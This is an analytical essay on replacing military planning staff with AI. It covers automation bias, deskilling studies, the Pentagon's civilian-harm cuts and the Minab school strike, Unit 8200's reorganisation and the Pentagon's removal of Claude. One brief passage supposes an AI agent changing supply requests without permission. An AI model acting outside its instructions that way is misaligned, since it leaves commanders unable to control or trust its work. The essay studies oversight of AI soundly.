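On 18 July 2025, officers on a US Army War College course for theatre headquarters staff played a war game about the Pacific. One team could use Scale AI's Donovan platform on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed.

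Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players based their thinking on it and took 30 minutes to realise it would not work. Even then, one of them defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The player's remark is a clear case of automation bias. What happened in the half hour before it is better described as anchoring, in which a first proposal influences all later thinking about a problem. Anchoring is harder to guard against because it can affect people who don't trust the machine at all. They may question every detail of the plan without ever asking whether to start from a different one.

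People can anchor on advice from other people as well as from AI. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. A traditional staff that starts from its chief's favourite plan could make the same mistake as the team at the War College.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They describe one team using a model that is now old, and they don't report how a team without AI did. The players also found the flaw themselves, so they could still exercise judgment, though they did so late. A team of several people can still catch errors if one member defers to the AI, but a team of two would have only one person left to judge independently.

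The facilitator noticed that Taiwan was missing from the cyber-attack exercise, held the same month. Only the facilitator knew that earlier classes had also started to leave Taiwan out once it was less prominent in the news. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply followed the model.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems. Both can track aircraft and missiles and, in their most automated mode, fire without a human decision. But the two services have run them very differently, and Kahn and colleagues use this contrast to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias.

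The Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, and critics said its training relied more on rote drills than on judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the shot, and the person approved firing at a misidentified target. Human confirmation added almost no protection in those cases because the operators exercised so little independent judgment.

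The Navy has several qualified officers and sailors identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automated mode. The Navy's training manuals warn that parts of the system may fail. This is closer to what critics of staff cuts want, which is several trained people who are prepared for the machine to be wrong.

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was a military aircraft and descending.

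These cases don't show how many reviewers a headquarters needs, because the two services differed in training and doctrine as well as staffing. The Vincennes case also shows that everyone on a well-staffed team can make the same mistake. That team shared a fear of attack, much as planners might share a faulty map. Extra reviewers help most when they form their judgments independently.

### Experience with AI and experience of the work

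Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to trust it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. Participants saw each aircraft for seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually got advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

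In an experiment with 9,000 participants, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the strongest backgrounds. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. This is a reason to test what people learn from the Army's planned eight-hour course on Maven. But the experiment included few experts, since only 25 participants answered its questions about AI correctly.

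Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, counting those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

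The cadets also considered the quality of the advice, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that its source had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, although this measure doesn't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's own first answer.

This is encouraging for supporters of smaller staffs, because most cadets resisted bad advice despite having no experience as staff officers. But it doesn't show why they did better than the public. The cadets were more accurate in the practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent, which was barely better than chance. Yet neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice. The surveys also took place three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was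 probably not representative of the average military, though he thought it showed how training could help.

The task in the trials used to measure automation bias was also much easier to check than a plan, because the right answer was visible in the picture. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which limits anchoring, whereas in a headquarters the AI's plan may be the first one anyone sees.

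Neither study tested experienced officers. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
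|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience partly protected people from the software's errors. The most and least experienced groups were less than three points apart when the software was right, but 26 points apart when it was wrong. A headquarters that judged its reviewers during a quiet period with reliable software could therefore easily conclude that senior people weren't worth their higher salaries.

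These results also give a rough idea of how many novices it would take to replace an expert. If readers made their mistakes independently, two very experienced radiologists would both be misled about 30 per cent of the time. It would take five or six inexperienced ones to do as well. This probably overstates how well the novices would do, since people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

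The exact figures won't apply to planning, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The pattern is more likely to apply, because planners also have to decide whether to believe a confident recommendation when the evidence is unclear.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with help from a language model. For some of them, the model's advice contained serious errors in three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But an army shouldn't assume that a few days of AI training can replace years of planning experience.

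### Whether reviewers lose skill when they use AI

Experienced reviewers may also become worse at working without the software. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland, which had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

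The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have tried less hard when they knew the AI was off. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

By contrast, a Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI and 27.2 per cent after it, which is not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it. After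 adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps in the last period than in the first, five found more and two hardly changed. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change among them.

The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI in other procedures, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while people use AI and return afterwards. If the same is true of planners, a headquarters that lost its network could recover its skill over a long war, but it might lack that skill if the network failed in the first days, while planners were still used to having help.

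Both studies may understate the risk for planners. Doctors who use AI still do the whole colonoscopy and look at every image, whereas planners who only review finished plans get much less practice at writing them, which they would have to do if the software failed. To keep that skill, a headquarters would probably have to make its staff write some plans without AI.

Learning with AI need not harm beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors after training and found that those who had learned with AI did better on later quality measures. The group is very small, but the result fits with the two young soldiers in Liverpool, who used software and still had to build the estimate themselves.

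### A few experts with good tools

Reformers can reply that a few experts with good software may do better than many tired generalists. A large Swedish trial of breast screening supports them. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their scans read either by two people, as usual, or with AI support. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the lighter workload didn't cause readers to miss more.

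Supporters of smaller staffs want this same combination of less human work and better results. But screening has advantages that planning lacks. The software marks a spot on an image, and an expert can look straight at it. The researchers could also wait to see who developed cancer, and they compared the two methods before anyone had to rely on the new one.

Some parts of a plan are easier to check than to produce. If software flags that a convoy will run out of fuel, a logistics officer can check the distance and the fuel consumption. With tools that show where each figure came from and how old it is, one good officer might well check more than three officers could by hand. Judging whether a whole plan will surprise the enemy is more like diagnosing a complicated illness, where checking an answer takes nearly as much thought as producing one.

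AI helped less with that kind of work. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92, so a reformer could fairly argue that the physicians were getting in the way. But the cases were written descriptions with no opponent trying to mislead the reader, and a model that does well on them might do much worse on reports that an enemy has planted.

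Better software could also make up for weaker reviewers, at least partly. Suppose the current software produces a serious flaw in 20 per cent of plans and reviewers catch half of these flaws, so 10 per cent of plans go ahead with one. Now suppose newer software produces a serious flaw in only 5 per cent of plans, but reviewers trust it so much that they catch just one flaw in five. Then only 4 per cent of plans go ahead with a flaw, and the commander is better off despite the weaker review.

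Reviewers probably do become more trusting. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) concludes from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts who use very accurate systems check less for themselves and consider fewer possibilities. This matters most when the error rate suddenly rises. If an enemy's deception pushed the newer software back to errors in 20 per cent of plans, its complacent reviewers would let 16 per cent through, more than under the old system. The case for relying on a few experts is therefore strongest when conditions resemble those in which the software was tested, and conditions in a war may not.

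### A second AI model as a reviewer

A headquarters short of reviewers could use a second AI model to check the first one's work. It would be fast and would not get tired, and it might catch errors that people overlook. Its value depends mainly on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

In the earlier illustration, 20 of the 100 flaws are invisible because the shared data are wrong. Suppose the second model makes the same mistake as the first on 20 of the other 80 and catches 90 per cent of the remaining 60. Alone, it misses 46 flaws, compared with 60 for one experienced reviewer and 40 for two. One experienced reviewer working with the second model misses 33. In this example, then, replacing one of the two reviewers with the model improves the result, but replacing both makes it worse.

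If the second model shared more than about 36 of those 80 mistakes, however, keeping the second person would be better. A headquarters should estimate this number before cutting the post, which it could do by planting flaws in practice plans and counting how many both models miss.

Choosing models from different companies might reduce the overlap, and GenAI.mil already offers several for unclassified work. But these models can still share much of their training text, including the same military doctrine. This is the algorithmic monoculture that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about. If both models are given the same out-of-date report about the bridge, neither will account for its being down. For the same reason, a second model given the War College's cyber-attack scenario might well have left out Taiwan too.

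When the two models give different answers, somebody has to decide which is right. If the first model estimates that a river crossing will take six hours and the second estimates ten, the commander needs an officer who can work out the crossing time without relying on either model.

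## Two cases in which specialists were cut as AI came in

The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff, and Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly cut its Arabic specialists, while both organisations were bringing in AI. Each then made a catastrophic mistake in the specialists' field. American missiles hit an Iranian school in February 2026, and Israeli intelligence failed to warn of Hamas's attack in October 2023. These cases come closest to a real test of what critics of staff cuts fear, but in both, several other things went wrong at the same time.

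### The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. The Biden administration responded by building up civilian-harm staff, specialists who assess risks to civilians before strikes and investigate harm afterwards. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 133 actions to complete by September 2025. Congress also passed a law requiring a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army runs the center, which advises and trains the commands that carry out strikes.

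Before a strike, these specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether non-combatants are there and suggest less dangerous ways to hit it. Some work as a red team, arguing against the planners' identification of a target. Central Command included both kinds of analyst in its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

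They also have sources that a targeting cell usually lacks. During a campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, the Center advised Central Command on which local organisations gave reliable reports of civilian harm.

The system was still unfinished when the cuts began, so nobody knows how well a complete one would have worked. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly met the other four. Officials from 14 organisations said they had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The committee in charge did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's final year.

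### Cuts without an announced decision

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to close or greatly shrink the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the 2022 plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June its budget request cut the programme's funding and posts.

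Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices had long since acted as if he had. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

The Center had about 40 people in January 2025, including contractors. By the end of September it had nine, seven civilians and two from the military. The annual report calls this a reduction of "approximately two thirds", but a fall from 40 to nine is about 78 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Some other commands kept part of their staff.

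The annual report attributes the Center's losses to "resourcing priority changes" across the department. It does not give AI as a reason, and the inspector general's account of the February proposals does not mention AI. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the reaction to civilian deaths since the cuts might lead to a partial restoration.

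The Army also stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that would have given every command the same way to report and store incidents. The developers had finished three of the five pre-launch releases, and commands were due to start using it on 1 October 2025.

In May 2026 Cooper said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped with such checks. But people would still have had to investigate the reports and record what they found, and Central Command had one person left on the team that would have done this.

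The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands said the losses also made forces less ready and put missions at greater risk. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the report but rejected its call for a plan to comply with the law.

Critics thought the report was too gentle. Wes Bryant, who ran harm assessments at the Center until the department forced him out, called it a "whitewash", though he has his own reasons to be harsh. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted concerns about the independence of the inspector general's office after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general. If the critics are right, the report is more likely to understate the damage than exaggerate it.

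### What the AI tools did

While it was losing staff, the Center worked on two AI projects that are easy to confuse. One added a layer of civilian information to the map in Maven. The Center developed this layer from experiments by the Army's civil-affairs troops, who deal with local populations. The Center then sent an experienced targeting technician to two corps exercises to adapt the layer, and another specialist produced a version for the larger regional commands.

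An unnamed defence official told The Intercept that this map layer gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That is plausible, because planners are more likely to consider a hospital if it appears on the screen they already use. But the official was comparing the map with and without the layer, so the remark doesn't show that nine people with the layer protect civilians better than 40 without it.

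The 97 per cent figure comes from the other project, an AI assistant. The Center gave AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used, its own guidance on civilian harm. The 18th Airborne Corps tried the assistant inside Maven during its Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2025. According to the annual report, the corps's civil-affairs staff needed 97 per cent less time to validate information about the civilian surroundings, which would cut a ten-hour check to 18 minutes.

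This 97 per cent cut applies only to the time spent validating information, which is one part of a civilian assessment, although press reports have applied it to the whole assessment. Suppose an officer spends ten hours validating information about a town, ten working out how to strike a target there safely and ten investigating the results. Cutting the first task to 18 minutes would reduce the total from 30 hours to 20.3, or by about a third. That would be a very good result for one piece of software, but it would not make up for losing 78 per cent of the staff.

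The report also leaves out how many items the staff validated, how long the work had taken before and whether the assistant missed any errors. Without that last detail, readers can't rule out that the assistant was fast because it skipped checks. The figure comes from the team that built the assistant, and from a single exercise. But three other Army corps asked for improved versions, so people outside the team thought it was worth having.

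The assistant also depends on the specialists. Its advice comes from guidance that the Center's staff wrote, and somebody has to revise that guidance when a new campaign shows it is wrong. The Center archived its guidance and training materials in a library open to the whole department, which preserves what the staff wrote down but not their contacts or their experience of difficult cases.

AI could still be essential to this work in a large war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, concluded in a study for the Center that commanders in such a war may have to assess harm across whole areas instead of one incident at a time. It recommended using AI to analyse the data. At the pace of the strikes on Iran, even 40 people could not have studied every target closely without help.

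The annual report never claims that the assistant was meant to replace anyone. The department was cutting the programme for its own reasons and did not attribute the cuts to AI. During the cuts, the specialists were building tools that might have let the remaining staff do more.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

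The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

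Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper how the error survived. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so staff had little time to finalise the list. With Maven, preparing proposed targets took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence about a target was old or inconsistent, but the officials could not explain why they expected this.

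This is a variant of automation bias. The staff believed that the machine had carried out a check when it had not, whereas in the usual form people accept a machine's answer over their own. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, and the company thought the staff were, that would explain why nobody checked it.

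No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, which the officials attributed to the staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not required but had become routine in recent years. The officials therefore say the cuts helped create the conditions for the strike, along with the outdated intelligence, the rush and too much reliance on AI.

None of this shows that the cuts caused the strike. The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site.

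The cuts could have left much less time to check each target. If Central Command's team had ten days to check 1,000 targets and worked ten hours a day, ten people could have spent an hour on each target, but one person could have spent only six minutes. An hour would have been enough to find a recent satellite image and see the football pitch, and six minutes might have been enough if the reviewer had known where to look.

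More time would not have helped a reviewer who checked only the targeting database, which listed the school as a military site. It also would not have helped a team that nobody consulted, and one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. A specialist who spotted the school would still have had to persuade a commander to drop a target from the opening day's list while the White House was demanding speed.

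The case for keeping the specialists is still strong here, because their job was to catch this kind of error. The evidence had been visible in commercial satellite images for years. To map the civilian surroundings of a target, specialists would have had to ask what the building was now used for, whereas the rest of the process started from an existing record of its use.

Palantir's later changes to Maven support the reformers. The company added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that these features had already caught some anomalies. Software can run such a check on all 1,000 targets, which even a ten-person team would struggle to do. But Palantir added it after the strike, and the Pentagon had cut its specialists a year earlier. A more careful reformer would have installed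 the check, tested it on old errors such as this one, and only then decided how many reviewers to keep.

Outsiders can't yet test the officials' account against the full report. An early internal review found that the United States was responsible, but the government has not said so publicly, and President Trump has suggested that Iran did it. The Los Angeles Times reported that United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that American forces had not done all they could to check whether the school was a military target. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

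The Pentagon's own report has been almost complete for months. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still ongoing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it.

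### Unit 8200's turn to engineers

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, intercepts phone calls, messages and other communications, and its analysts work out what they mean. AI played a more direct part in its staffing changes than in the Pentagon's, because the unit's leaders wanted software to do more of the analysis. Yossi Sariel took command in 2021 and that year published a book under his initials arguing for teams that combine people and AI.

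The fullest account of Sariel's changes is a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war. It unleashed it in Gaza*. According to the Post's sources, he reorganised the unit around engineers and cut the number of Arabic specialists. One source said that by October 2023, 60 per cent of the staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice the share ten years earlier. It also reportedly became harder for junior analysts to take a warning directly to senior commanders.

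The figure of 60 per cent comes from one unnamed person, and it does not by itself show that the unit cut Arabic specialists. That claim depends on what the sources said. If engineers went from 30 to 60 per cent of the unit, everyone else went from 70 to 40 per cent. A unit of constant size would have lost about 43 per cent of its non-engineers. But if the unit had grown by 75 per cent over the decade, it could have doubled the engineers' share without losing anybody.

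Losing such people could matter a great deal. Suppose a Hamas commander tells his men to be ready for a wedding on Saturday. Software can translate the sentence correctly but file it as a family event. An analyst who has listened to the same man for five years may know that he never discusses family on that phone. She also needs to be able to tell her own commanders, so the reported loss of access to them could be as serious as the loss of Arabic skills.

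### Other explanations for October 2023

The Israeli military's inquiries, which it published in February 2025, attributed the intelligence failure mainly to other causes. They found that for years Israeli intelligence had believed Hamas was deterred, wanted quiet in Gaza and could not launch a large invasion. The military also treated Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, as the greater threats and gave them priority for intelligence resources.

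There is good evidence of the fixed belief. Bergman and Goldman (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall. The plan described an invasion much like the one that followed, but Israeli officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities.

In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She insisted it was real, but the warning went no further.

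The loss of Arabic does not appear to have been the main problem in this case, because the analyst correctly understood what the unit had intercepted and her superiors rejected her conclusion. She had the language skill but lacked the standing to change anyone's mind. More Arabic specialists might have produced more warnings like hers, and several might have been harder to dismiss than one, but the same colonel might have dismissed them too.

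The shift of resources also did damage of its own. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it thought the effort was a waste. Neither analysts nor software could interpret those conversations, because nobody had recorded them.

These explanations are compatible, because one could lead to another. A leader who is sure that Hamas wants quiet will see little risk in moving Arabic specialists off Gaza or ending the radio monitoring. A large investment in AI may also have made such a leader more confident that the unit would notice anything important. Only this last step would connect the failure to AI, and it has the weakest support, since the evidence comes mainly from former officers looking back after a disaster.

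The Israeli case gives a strong reason to protect junior analysts' access to senior commanders, but it doesn't show that AI replaced the Arabic specialists and then missed what they would have caught. A headquarters that lets software summarise its analysts' work for the commander could weaken that access without cutting any posts.

### Rebuilding Arabic and analysis in Israel

The leaders responsible left during 2024. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, announced his resignation in April, and Shlomi Binder replaced him in August. Sariel announced his resignation in September and accepted responsibility for his part in the failure.

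In July 2025, Israel's Army Radio described Binder's plan for restoring language skills. The plan called for everyone in the intelligence directorate to have studied Islam by the end of 2026, and for half to have studied Arabic as well by then. The directorate set up a department to teach both subjects. It also planned courses in the dialects spoken in Iraq and by the Houthis in Yemen, which analysts trained on Palestinian Arabic can find hard to follow.

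The military also decided to reopen Telem, a department that encouraged Israeli schools to teach Arabic and Middle Eastern studies, about six years after closing it to save money. The closure came around 2019, two years before Sariel took command, and the number of pupils learning Arabic then fell. At least part of the shortage of Arabic speakers therefore began with a budget cut unrelated to AI.

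Israel has continued to work on AI while it rebuilds. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been developing a large language model trained on intercepted conversations in Arabic. The unit will need people with excellent Arabic to judge whether such a model correctly interprets slang, jokes and threats, so the two efforts could support each other.

In October 2026 the plan's deadline was still more than two months away. The directorate may meet it, but the targets count people who have taken courses, and a soldier can finish an Arabic course without being able to follow two men talking quickly over a bad line. The targets also don't measure whether a colonel would now listen to the analyst.

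The schools will take longer. Israelis are usually drafted at 18, so a pupil who began Arabic at 15 in the autumn of 2025 would not reach Unit 8200 until about 2028. She would then have to learn how a particular commander in Gaza or Yemen talks, and most conscripts leave after two or three years.

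## How quickly a lost planning staff could be rebuilt

Israel is taking years to restore its Arabic skills, but a headquarters that had cut its planners and then stopped trusting its AI might need planners again within days. The Pentagon's experience in 2026 suggests that an army can replace one AI model with another in under a year, but it takes about ten years to develop an experienced planner. Substitutes could be found faster, but there would be too few if many headquarters needed them at the same time.

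### How an army could stop trusting its AI

An army can lose a working AI tool through a contract dispute, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's Claude in 2026. A supplier could also withdraw its model or go bankrupt.

A model can also turn out to be unreliable or act outside its instructions. If an agent starts changing supply requests without permission, the commander has to decide, before anyone knows how many plans it has affected, whether to switch it off.

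The government can stop trusting an AI company even if nobody shows that the company tampered with its model. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, after a judge had struck down the other in August. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited the model's past refusals of government tasks, although the company had later resolved these. Other AI companies train and update their models too, so a future government could make a similar case against one of them. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing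 Bid*, 2026).

An enemy could also corrupt the data. Richards and Arrington advise any force facing a capable opponent to assume that its data will get worse during a war. If a staff discovered that false reports about fuel depots had been entering its shared map for three weeks, it could no longer rely on any estimate that used those reports, even if the software was working perfectly. People would have to go back to the original sources and rebuild the estimates.

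### Why headquarters could not lend each other planners

A headquarters that is short of planners can usually borrow some from others, but not if they are all short at once. Suppose ten headquarters each need 20 planners to work by hand, and each has cut its planners to eight because AI does the rest. If a local network failure cuts off the software at one of them, it needs 12 more planners, and the other nine can lend one or two each. If all ten use the same model and the Pentagon withdraws it, they need 120 more planners in total, and none of them has any to lend.

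A shared model can look safer than separate ones for a long time. If ten headquarters have separate systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, the army should expect a failure at one of them about every two years, which will give it regular practice at coping. If they share one model with the same 5 per cent chance, the army should expect a failure only about every 20 years, but each failure will hit all ten headquarters. The average loss is the same in both cases. An army with the shared model might go through several rounds of staff cuts before it had its first failure.

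Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has accepted part of this argument. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The department now wants several models. Having several should make a ban or a faulty model easier to cope with, provided staffs have practised switching. It gives much less protection against corrupted data, which would cause errors in every model's output.

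### The removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* described a 6 March memo ordering commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. At the time, no other AI company had models running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

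The memo offered exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". A headquarters that had cut its planners would have had a stronger claim to an exemption than one whose planners could still do the work by hand. If many headquarters had made such cuts, the Pentagon would have to choose between keeping a model it distrusted and letting some of its planning stop.

In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, an official said some people had gone back to Microsoft Excel for tasks they used to give Claude, such as searching large data sets. Developers stood to lose agents they had built. Two people familiar with Maven said it contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying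 a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The switch went faster than that. In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, between seven and eight months after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline.

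But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which seems to conflict with Michael's account unless they meant earlier months or different parts of the system. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who has studied automation bias, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play".

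Michael's most recent description was narrower than the October announcement and did not rule out all use of Claude. According to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account on the website Freedom Bunker, he was asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or supply chain work.

Accounts of the replacements also differ. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. An IT contractor had told Reuters in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved after March, but Michael also had a reason to speak well of them because he was defending a policy.

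The removal of Claude is good evidence that the Pentagon can replace one AI with another, but it didn't test whether staffs can work without AI, because most kept using Claude until a substitute was ready. If a model failed suddenly in a war, there would be no such overlap. The nearest thing to a test of planning without AI was the tasks that went back to Excel, but those involved searching data by hand, which is much easier than planning a campaign by hand.

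Manual work is still common on the Pentagon's unclassified networks. One official told Vincent that a job took 20 minutes at home with Claude and four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox. But another official now refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. That rule will teach people to use the tools, but if it spreads, junior staff may never produce a document without them.

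### Why an army cannot hire a major

An army takes in nearly all its officers as lieutenants and promotes them from within, so it can't readily hire experienced planners the way a company that has cut too many managers can hire some from its competitors. It can bring in doctors and lawyers at a higher rank because civilian hospitals and law firms have already trained them, but no civilian employer trains people to plan a division's attack.

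Majors and lieutenant colonels do much of the planning in a large American headquarters. Before taking these jobs, they have led soldiers, worked on smaller staffs and usually attended a staff college. An officer usually becomes a major after about ten years, so if the Army decided in 2027 that it needed more majors than its existing junior officers could provide, the extra ones would arrive in about 2037.

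A temporary saving can turn into a long shortage. Suppose a branch of an army takes in 100 lieutenants a year. Forty of them stay to become majors after ten years and spend six years in that rank, so the branch always has 240 majors. Then suppose it halves its intake from 2027 to 2030, because software is doing the junior officers' work, and afterwards returns to 100 a year.

| Year | New majors | Total majors |
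|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 40 | 240 |
| 2037 | 20 | 220 |
| 2038 | 20 | 200 |
| 2039 | 20 | 180 |
| 2040 | 20 | 160 |
| 2041 and 2042 | 40 | 160 |
| 2043 | 40 | 180 |
| 2044 | 40 | 200 |
| 2045 | 40 | 220 |
| 2046 | 40 | 240 |

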